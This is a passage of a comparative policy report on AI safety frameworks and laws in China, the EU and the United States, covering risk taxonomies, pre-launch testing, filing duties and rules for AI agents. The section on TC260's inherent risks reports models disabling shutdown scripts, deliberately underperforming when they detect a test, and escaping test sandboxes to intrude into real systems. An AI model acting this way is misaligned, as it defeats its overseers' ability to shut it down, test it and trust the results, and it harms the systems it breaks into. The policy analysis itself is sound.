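Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, keeps the three classes and the three grading criteria. OhmyNews lists five-level grading as an addition, but version 2.0 already had the five levels. The newer element it reports is a system of detailed rules for each industry. Chinese state television stressed that the new version puts more weight on matching safeguards to the level of risk, in a report carried in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

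The largest structural change is that AI agents and "embodied" AI (robots and other physical machines) now have their own headings among the application risks. Wen connects this to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks, whose online errors can cause damage in the physical world. The Chinese text reflects the same concern by giving about nine pages to an appendix on managing agents and about two to the whole class of derivative risks.

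### From a future danger to reported incidents

The passages closest to Western safety research are in TC260's discussion of inherent risks. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around its safeguards. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its capabilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A separate box describes cases the industry has reported. Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were in a test and, to get a more favourable result, concealed what they had done or deliberately performed worse, a tactic researchers call "sandbagging". Still others, trying to raise their test scores, exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes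 models harder to control and interrupt, and their safety tests harder to trust.

If a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, the regulator learns less from a good result. This matters for any regime that relies on testing before launch, as China's does.

TC260 does not name the models, but the cases resemble ones reported outside China. The third matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, similarly bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

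Comparing these passages with version 1.0 gives good evidence of movement. In two years, the framework went from describing loss of control as a possible future risk to describing it as a group of behaviours with reported examples. The reported incidents probably caused this change. Chinese and Western experts were reading about the same events, so TC260 could arrive at a similar list without adopting anyone else's rules.

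The cybersecurity passages follow the same pattern. TC260 first describes attackers misusing AI, which now lets them launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. It then describes a different danger, that an agent with a legitimate task could decide on an attack and carry it out by itself. In serious cases, it says, this could cause widespread incidents without warning.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes signs of a "self-accelerating" trend in which models optimise their own learning and improve themselves, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology could exceed what humans can predict and control. The same concern is behind much of the American debate about slowing down frontier AI, although TC260's response in the preface is mild, saying that the trend requires attention and vigilance.

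One reason may be that, according to The Standard, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. The framework's statement of principles suggests a similar attitude. It calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, but it also makes promoting AI innovation "the first priority" (第一要务).

### Several meanings of "loss of control"

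The fifth principle in version 3.0 is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. How close this is to Western policy depends on what "loss of control", or *shikong* (失控), means.

The Chinese term for "loss of control" has no settled technical definition. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found none in Chinese writing on AI and derived two senses from ordinary usage. In the first, a machine stops working according to its rules or to what people want. In the second, humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a wall is out of control in the first sense but not the second, because someone can still switch it off.

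Version 3.0 uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for dangers of very different scale. In the section on robots, it describes a single machine that malfunctions and causes others around it to fail. The principle on loss of control gives agents' behaviour as its main example. The introduction to the risk list places AI that escapes human control altogether among the derivative risks, next to effects on culture and the environment.

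The EU Code of Practice defines loss of control more narrowly, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication, self-improvement and the pursuit of power. TC260's passages on deceptive models and self-improvement fit this definition well, but its passage on malfunctioning warehouse robots does not. Counting how often *shikong* ("loss of control") appears in Chinese documents would therefore exaggerate the agreement.

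"Alignment" has a similar problem. In one place, TC260 uses it much as Western researchers do, when describing training that fails to make a model absorb its safety rules. In another, it warns that false or biased training data can disrupt the alignment of a model's values and lead the model to produce illegal information. In China, illegal information includes political content, so being well aligned by this standard partly means following the censorship rules.

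### The European and international lists

The EU Code's list is short because it covers only "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- loss of control
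- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of important decision-makers

The same four risks appear in documents that apply the Code. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, used them in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which it based on the Code's third draft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for each of them.

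The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, has a wider scope and divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Unlike the EU, the report uses "systemic risks" to mean effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

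This division is close to TC260's. Malfunctions correspond roughly to inherent risks, malicious use to application risks, and the report's systemic risks to derivative ones. According to United Daily News' *數發部公告AI風險分類框架* (2026), Taiwan's government also adopted a list of 20 risks in July 2026 with nearly the same three divisions: defects in the technology, problems in use, and effects on society and the environment.

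The international report summarises evidence and does not set safeguards, so the table shows only whether it names a risk. For the Chinese framework, "countermeasures" means that TC260 has a chapter of technical responses to that class of risk.

| Risk | TC260 Framework | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Named in 2.0; keep sensitive data out of training | Named; developer sets risk tiers and safeguards | Chemical and biological weapons named |
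| Cyberattacks | Named; countermeasures | Named; developer sets risk tiers and safeguards | Named |
| Loss of control | Named; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Named; developer sets risk tiers and safeguards | Named |
| Mass manipulation | Named as "cognitive warfare", according to OhmyNews | Named; developer sets risk tiers and safeguards | Named |
| False or unreliable output | Named; countermeasures | Outside the four | Named |
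| Effects on jobs | Named since 2.0; countermeasures | Outside the four | Named |
| Fundamental rights | Partly covered, as "lawful rights and interests" | A type of harm to consider when looking for further risks | Partly covered, as human autonomy |
| Ideological security | Named, according to OhmyNews | Absent | Absent |
| Foreign export controls | Named | Absent | Absent |

The first three rows support the case for convergence. They also show a difference in method, because the EU Code ties each of its four risks to a decision about a particular model. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which follows the final version of the Code, the developer divides each risk into tiers, chooses safeguards for every tier, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the tiers should describe what a model can do in measurable terms.

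TC260 grades many kinds of risk on one five-level scale. One of its three criteria, the level of intelligence, concerns the model's general abilities. The other two concern where people use the system and how many people use it.

The two methods could rank the same system differently. Suppose a model with very few users can give expert help in making a pathogen more dangerous. That ability alone could put it in a high tier under the Code. Under the Chinese criteria, its intelligence would raise its grade, but its small number of users would lower it. A companion chatbot with 100 million users might get a high Chinese grade because of its reach without reaching any EU tier. The two methods will be much easier to compare if TC260's planned national standard on grading includes separate tests for dangerous abilities.

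### What only the Chinese lists contain

OhmyNews argues that the United States and China mean different things by AI risk. It says Americans fear technology that escapes from humans, while China fears technology that escapes from the order of the state and society. As evidence, it cites six items in version 3.0 that it did not find in American documents: illegal information that threatens ideological security, cognitive warfare, "information cocoons", damage to cultural diversity, an "intelligence gap", and the limits that carbon targets place on AI.

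This contrast is overstated, because only one of the six items, ideological security, clearly belongs to the Chinese political system. An information cocoon is what English speakers usually call a filter bubble, which Europeans and Americans have long worried about. The other four are also on Taiwan's list: harm to the environment, unequal distribution of AI's benefits, the declining value of human cultural work, and cognitive warfare, the use of propaganda and disinformation to change how a population thinks. Taiwan is a democracy, and its government regards Beijing as the likely source of such propaganda.

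Even where the frameworks use the same name for a risk, they may be meant to protect different things. In the EU, harmful manipulation depends on whether someone deceives or pressures people on a large scale. The Chinese concept also depends on whether a message threatens the political system. In April 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned about data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in a model's training data. Western security researchers study the same attack, but United Daily News' *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* (2026) reports that the first harm on the ministry's list was to political and ideological security, because foreign enemies could use the technique to smear the Party and the government. Harms to statistics, medical advice and consumer protection came afterwards.

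The minister, Chen Yixin, gave a fuller account in an article published on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises his six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive war".
2. AI changes the balance between cyberattack and defence. Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
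3. Spying and leaks increase, partly because Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use blacklists, export controls and closed technology to hold others back.
5. AI develops faster than the laws, ethical principles and institutions meant to govern it.
6. AI transforms warfare, as Chen thinks it did in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

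Only the second risk closely matches one of the EU's four, though the first overlaps with another, harmful manipulation. None of the six is about a model escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. EU AI law doesn't cover the sixth because it excludes military systems.

The two lists came out within a day of each other, so timing cannot explain the differences between them. The more likely reason is that they come from different kinds of institutions. TC260 brings together technical experts, while Chen runs an intelligence and security service, and his article presents AI mainly as a tool that others might use against China. His remedies include stronger Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI security, and regular guidance for companies and government departments. Convergence in the TC260 Framework is therefore little evidence of how the security ministry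 ranks the same dangers.

Version 3.0 has some of the same geopolitical content. Besides the entry on export controls, it has an appendix on trustworthy AI that, OhmyNews reports, includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These principles concern relations between states. A developer could not test a model for them, and they have no counterpart in the EU Code.

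### Where the foreign lists are stronger

Fundamental rights are more firmly established in the European system. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to these rights, and the Code tells developers to consider such harm when they look for risks beyond the four. Under EU law, a person can also claim these rights against a government.

TC260 covers several problems that affect people's rights, including discrimination by algorithms, unlawful collection of personal data and false statements about individuals. It refers generally to the public's "lawful rights and interests" (合法权益), meaning those that Chinese law grants. These rights protect people from companies and criminals more clearly than from the state. This helps explain why Siddiqui and colleagues rated privacy as the only risk with weak overlap between American and Chinese documents, even though both mention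 it often.

The European advantage is limited. TC260 names bias directly, while none of the Code's four fixed risks is itself a rights violation. A company could therefore examine all four thoroughly and learn little about whether its model discriminates.

### Whether naming a risk costs anything

A sceptic could accept all this and still find it unimportant, because the framework has no legal force. TC260 can add any danger to it without any company having to change its behaviour. The framework is also aimed at foreign readers. CAC attached an English translation to its announcements of the first two versions, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes, and it presented version 2.0 as a step towards cross-border cooperation. A list that resembles Western ones could help China's reputation even if the framework changed little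 in practice.

Remarks by Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at CAC's data and technology centre, give this objection some support. He told state television that compliance testing was still incomplete. According to CNR, he said China urgently needed regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. These problems are fairly well understood, so if routine tests for them are missing, reliable tests for a model that conceals its abilities are probably further away.

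Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, sounded more confident in the same broadcast. He described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This does not necessarily contradict Wang, because Li was describing the arrangement that officials want, which can exist on paper even if some of the tests it needs do not exist.

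The best reply to the sceptic is that Chinese frameworks often come before standards. In the interview excerpted by China Daily, Wen told China Central Television that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. China has already gone beyond general principles on some of the subjects it covers, issuing a technical guidance document on identities for AI agents and starting to draft a mandatory standard on agent safety. Companies can therefore read TC260's list as at least a warning of what regulators may ask about next.

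But the reply works better for some risks than for others. Engineers can specify labels for AI-generated content and identities for agents, and inspectors can check them. Nobody, in China or elsewhere, has an equally simple test for deception or recursive self-improvement. The risks most important to the case for convergence are therefore also the hardest to write standards for, and past success with labelling does not show that such standards will follow.

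Listing American export controls as a risk fits Chinese foreign policy, so it reveals little about TC260's views on safety. The entry on open-weight models reveals more, because China's leading developers have promoted such models heavily, which makes their risks less convenient to name. TC260 acknowledges that others can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that a developer cannot repair every copy after release. It softens the point by also criticising closed models for safety rules that outsiders cannot inspect. Even so, the entry suggests that TC260 has some interest in the problem, since an official committee with none would have had good reason to leave it out.

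Companies are beginning to use the same terms. DeepSeek has published a policy on what it calls "systemic risks", the EU's term, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

The report on frontier risks that Sacks describes, from a body linked to CAC, is another sign that these ideas have reached official circles. It adds less if the same body helped draft version 3.0, because the two documents would then reflect the views of one group of experts. Xinhua's list of drafters includes two bodies close to the regulator, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre. A similar text from the industry ministry or the state security ministry would be stronger evidence that concern about loss of control has spread through the government.

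## What the law requires of developers in China, the EU and the United States

Chinese law requires developers to do more before a public launch than European or American law does, but it does not require them to test for the dangers that European and American lawmakers prioritize. Much of the difference comes from how each system decides which models to regulate. China's strictest rules depend on a service's audience, while those in the EU, California and New York depend on the amount of computing power used in training.

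### From training to filing in China

The central Chinese text is the Interim Measures, 24 articles that CAC and six other agencies put into effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface (AGORA's English version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Companies and universities that build or use such models without offering them to the public are exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without these rules applying.

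Every provider that serves the public must use data from lawful sources, act against discrimination, handle complaints and label synthetic images and video. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how workers tagged it and how the algorithm works.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out an anquan assessment and file their algorithms. It sets no minimum number of users or level of capability for these duties. A general chatbot that discusses the news with the public easily fits the description. A model that only designs proteins could be more dangerous but is probably not covered.

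The article refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a provider to file within ten working days of starting a service. It does not itself require filing before launch, but CAC has added a stricter procedure that does. The developer applies to CAC's provincial office, which examines the application and sends it to the national regulator, and the service cannot open to the public until the filing is complete. A company whose product runs on someone else's filed model usually needs only a lighter local registration.

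Under the requirements TC260 published in February 2024, the developer includes a report on its anquan assessment in the filing. The current tests for that assessment are in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard developed from those requirements.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The 31 risks in the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation fall into five groups. Eight are types of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to subversion, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers from services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

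A developer needs a library of forbidden keywords and three banks of questions, which it uses to check its training data and then the model.

| What the developer checks | Minimum preparation | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items of each type by hand; 10% of the data by software | At least 96% clean by hand and 98% by software |
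| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None |
| Model output | Bank of 2,000 questions, updated monthly; 1,000 answers checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | No more than 5% refused |

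The standard's main text requires the limit on bad data sources and the 90 per cent pass rate. The other figures come from an appendix marked "for reference", though a developer that ignored them would put its filing at risk. CSET, which translated the standard, is unsure how far officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the politics and discrimination groups, but only 20 on each of the other 14. The banks must also cover every language the service supports.

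The bank of questions that a model should answer covers China's political system, national image, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China, and any reply that contains one of the 31 risks counts against the model in the separate output test. This may help explain the stock answers Colville received when he asked chatbots about Uyghur culture.

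All these tests examine the text, images or sound that a model produces in reply to a prompt. The standard counts only raw output, before any outside filter changes it, so the tests measure the model itself. But they measure how often it produces forbidden content, and a model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on a particular risk, a model that fails all 50 loses only 2.5 percentage points.

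This kind of average makes some sense for insults or factual errors, where each bad answer does limited harm, but little for weapons, where one correct set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen could matter more than 999 harmless replies. In dangerous-capability evaluations, testers therefore try to find the most a model can do, often by giving it tools and many attempts.

The Chinese standard has no test of this kind for weapons, cyber offence or loss of control. A developer could include a question about explosives in its question bank under "promotion of terrorism" or other illegal content, but the assessor would check only whether the model gave a forbidden answer. The standard does require code audits, searches for backdoors and separate systems for training and for serving users, but these measures protect the model from attack and do not test whether it could be used to carry one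 out.

TC260's 2024 requirements were slightly closer to Western rules. They included a clause covering chemical and biological weapons, malware, and AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The 2025 standard leaves that clause out, which makes little practical difference because the clause set no test or pass mark. But on these dangers, the text that matters for filing moved away from Western rules in the same year that version 2.0 of the TC260 Framework moved towards them.

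### Labels, companion chatbots and research

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). They require a visible or audible label telling people that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifying the provider. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find one. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format, so labelling is one of the few areas of Chinese AI policy where principles have been turned into compulsory technical requirements.

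China has had separate rules for companion chatbots since 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists their aims as healthy development and the protection of national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional contact, but not customer service, study aids or office assistants.

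A companion service provider must submit a safety assessment to CAC's provincial office before launch, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It must submit another when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when new technology changes the service significantly. The assessment covers training data, the provider's response to users in extreme distress, and its protection of children and elderly people. App stores must check that a service has completed the required steps before listing it.

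Providers also may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a reminder for every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears to be planning suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Alongside these protections, the rules impose the same political censorship as other Chinese AI rules.

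The fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins, they ordinarily range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for cases that harm people's lives or health. Regulators can also order a company to shut down the service, which is a much stronger threat.

China has also begun to regulate some of the research that the Interim Measures exempt. Measures on ethics review from March 2026 apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that carry out AI work in China, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). An organisation's own ethics committee reviews its projects, but outside experts must re-examine three kinds:

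- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect emotions, life or health
- algorithms that can steer public attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is critical

The rule on autonomous systems could lead experts to ask about loss of control. But whether it applies depends on where people plan to use a system, so it would miss a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities and no planned use in the settings the rule covers. A project that has already completed filing, including an ethics review, can skip the second review by experts.

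The amended Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main national laws, now addresses AI and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The article gives regulators a stronger legal basis for future rules, but does not itself require developers to run tests or submit reports.

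### What happens after harm

The Supreme People's Court's position of September 2026 is more lenient than Sacks suggests by citing it as an example of Chinese strictness. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the court's 24 provisions are a judicial policy document, which guides judges in applying existing law and creates no new law. For most harm caused by AI, the injured person has to prove that the company was at fault. The court said it chose this rule to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young.

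This fits an earlier Chinese judgment. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the judges treated a chatbot as a service, not a product, so the strict rules on defective products did not apply. By contrast, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, and a person injured by defective software does not have to prove negligence.

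The Chinese position still gives companies a reason to test. In deciding whether a company was at fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent its system was, whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and what it did to prevent it. In copyright cases, they may also require a developer that denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data. Records of tests and data sources could therefore help a company in court as well as in a filing.

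### The European duties

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to warrant the stricter duties for systemic-risk models.

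Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial tests (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attack. Under separate rules, providers of almost all general-purpose models, whatever their size, must keep technical documentation, help companies that build on the model understand it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

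A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice writes a framework, tests the model against the Code's four fixed risks and sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time of launch. The report explains the tests, the safeguards and why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. In most cases, outside evaluators must also examine the model. A company that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

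The EU does not require official approval before a model is launched, but the Commission can act afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began a year earlier, so for twelve months companies had to comply but could not be fined. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

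### The American state laws

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and other major changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model trained with 9×10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2×10^25 would therefore be covered.

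The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (AGORA, 2025) focuses on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the law, a model could do this by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The list overlaps heavily with the EU Code's four risks but leaves out mass manipulation.

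California places the most requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and update it yearly, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). These assessments include the risks of models used only internally, which China's filing system does not cover. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

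California law lets developers decide which tests to run and how much risk is acceptable. They must publish the thresholds they choose and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious developer may therefore face stricter requirements than a careless one, though outsiders can see the difference because the thresholds are public.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and uses the same 10^26 threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and lawmakers aligned some key definitions with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Act does not cover companies that only host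 a model or build products on it.

New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the state, renew them every two years and help pay for the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

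The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An early version of the bill would have required third-party auditors to check that care, but MultiState reports that lawmakers removed the requirement. SB 315 in Illinois provides for outside audits from 2028.

### One model released in three places

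Suppose a Chinese company with annual revenue of €2 billion trains a general-purpose model using 3×10^26 operations. Training starts on 1 October 2026 and runs at a steady rate for 90 days. The company wants to launch a public chatbot in China, the EU and the United States on 1 March 2027, and it has signed the EU Code.

The model passes the European threshold on 4 October, after one thirtieth of the training run. The company must notify the Commission by 18 October. It planned the size of the run, so it probably knew earlier that the model would pass the threshold. In that case, the two-week notification period also began earlier. The model passes the Californian and New York threshold on 31 October. Passing these thresholds does not change what Chinese law requires of the company.

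The table lists the main work for the launch. The last column shows whether the company could reuse the work behind each document in another jurisdiction, not whether a foreign regulator would accept the document itself.

| Place | Document | Test or work behind it | Recipient | Date | Reusable elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assessment report for filing | GB/T 45654 tests; checks of training data | CAC's provincial office, then CAC | Before launch | Data records: yes. Test scores: mostly no |
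| China | Algorithm filing | Description of how the system works | CAC | By 15 March 2027 | Partly, in EU documentation |
| China | Visible and hidden labels | Check that the labels work | Users and platforms | From launch | Partly, for EU labelling |
| EU | Notice of systemic risk | Count of training operations | Commission | By 18 October 2026 | Yes, in California and New York |
| EU | Safety framework | Risk thresholds and planned safeguards | AI Office | Before launch | Yes, in California and New York |
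| EU | Model report | Dangerous-capability evaluations, usually with outside evaluators | AI Office | By launch | Yes, in California and New York |
| EU | Technical documentation | Records of design and training | AI Office on request; part of it to companies building on the model | By launch | Partly, in all three places |
| EU | Training data summary | Records of data sources | Public | By launch | Data records: yes, in China |
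| California | Framework and transparency report | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Public | Framework before launch; report by launch | Yes, in New York and the EU |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use | Tests of the model inside the company | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | Partly, in the EU |
| New York | Framework and transparency report | Much the same as in California | Public | By launch | Yes, in California and the EU |
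| New York | Disclosure statement | Company information | Department of Financial Services | Renewed every two years | No |
| Illinois | Audit | Outside examination | Auditor | From 2028 | Too early to know |

The weapons and cyberattack evaluations would be the most reusable. The company could run them once, describe them in full to the AI Office and publish shorter accounts for California and New York. It would have to adjust the wording and add the European test for mass manipulation. These evaluations would not satisfy any of the tests in China's GB/T 45654.

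The Chinese question banks would be equally hard to use abroad. Questions about discrimination could help the company with the EU Code's wider check for harm to fundamental rights, but those on subversion or heroic martyrs would have no use in a European or American report. The AI Office would also learn little from a 93 per cent pass rate, because that single score combines political offences, privacy violations and factual errors.

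Training-data records are easier to reuse. The Chinese standard requires a developer to keep licences for open datasets, contracts for commercial data and collection records for material it gathered itself. The developer could use the same files to write its European summary and to show that it had respected copyright. It might find the summary easier to write than an American rival would, because it would already have sorted its sources for CAC.

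China is the only place where officials could prevent the launch on 1 March by not completing a procedure. If the filing were still open, the company could release the model in Europe and the United States while Chinese users waited. As a company from outside the EU, it would first need to appoint a representative there, but would not need anyone's permission. A serious mistake could later cost it more in Europe, where fines can reach 3 per cent of its revenue, or €60 million, than in California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation.

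If the company gave the chatbot a personality and sold it as a virtual friend, China would require another assessment before launch. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, would also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and a reminder to minors every three hours. China intervenes earlier than California and goes further by banning virtual partners for minors.

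### Overlap and the missing tests

Labelling is the clearest area of overlap. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties began to apply in August 2026, 11 months after the Chinese rules, with extra time for systems already on the market. Both China and the EU now have labelling rules in force, although China's specify the format in more detail and give platforms more to do. One side did not necessarily copy the other, since European lawmakers had agreed on their text in 2024.

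Documentation requirements overlap less closely. Chinese, European and American rules all make developers record how they built or tested a model, but for different readers. CAC wants to know whether the training data contained banned material and whether the model outputs it. The AI Office needs to judge whether the company has controlled large-scale risks. California and New York make much of the information public, unlike the Chinese filing system and the EU's confidential model reports.

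China goes further than the EU and the United States in requiring filing, which gives officials control over launches, and in its rules for companion chatbots. But it has no legal equivalent to the duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, or to the American requirement to publish a safety framework. A developer that does not release a dangerous model to the public also has less to report in China than in California. Chinese regulators could add a dangerous-capability evaluation to the next version of GB/T 45654 and check it through filing, without changing the whole system.

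Since 2024, Europe and the American states have moved closer to each other on legal duties for the most capable models than China has to either. New York has aligned its definitions with California's, and developers can now use a single set of evaluations for both states and the EU. Over the same period, China's main test for public models has become more detailed but has lost its only mention of weapons, malware and self-replication.

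## Rules for AI agents

AI agents are a better test of convergence than chatbots because most governments began writing guidance on agents at about the same time, when no country had a finished set of rules for others to copy. If two texts match, their dates and details sometimes show whether the drafters borrowed from each other, used the same earlier source or reached the same answer independently.

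The first texts on AI agents came out within seven months of one another. In October 2025, China got a voluntary standard, the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025). Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The framework was the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents, according to the digital ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). On 1 May, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*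 (2026).

China's main policy on agents followed on 8 May. Its drafters had time to read Singapore's framework, but had probably written most of the policy before the six agencies published their document.

### The May 2026 Opinions

CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning commission) and MIIT issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Much of the text promotes the use of agents. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority areas, including energy, healthcare, the courts and banking.

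The most distinctive safety clause divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make by itself. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users must know about an agent's autonomous actions and keep the "ultimate decision-making authority" over them. The agent must also stay within the permission the user gave.

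The clause does not say which decisions fall into each category. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent could make payments, delete files or approve loans without asking the user, and the Opinions leave such questions to later rules. They also don't define what having the final say means when an action takes less than a second. A user still has some control over a hotel booking that can be cancelled the next day, but not over a confidential email that the agent has already sent.

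The Opinions treat loss of control mainly as a security fault, closer to a malfunction than to an agent resisting correction. They put "loss of operational control" at the end of a list that includes data poisoning, privacy leaks, altered algorithms and system vulnerabilities. They propose research into attack detection, permission management and limits on behaviour, along with methods for testing agents.

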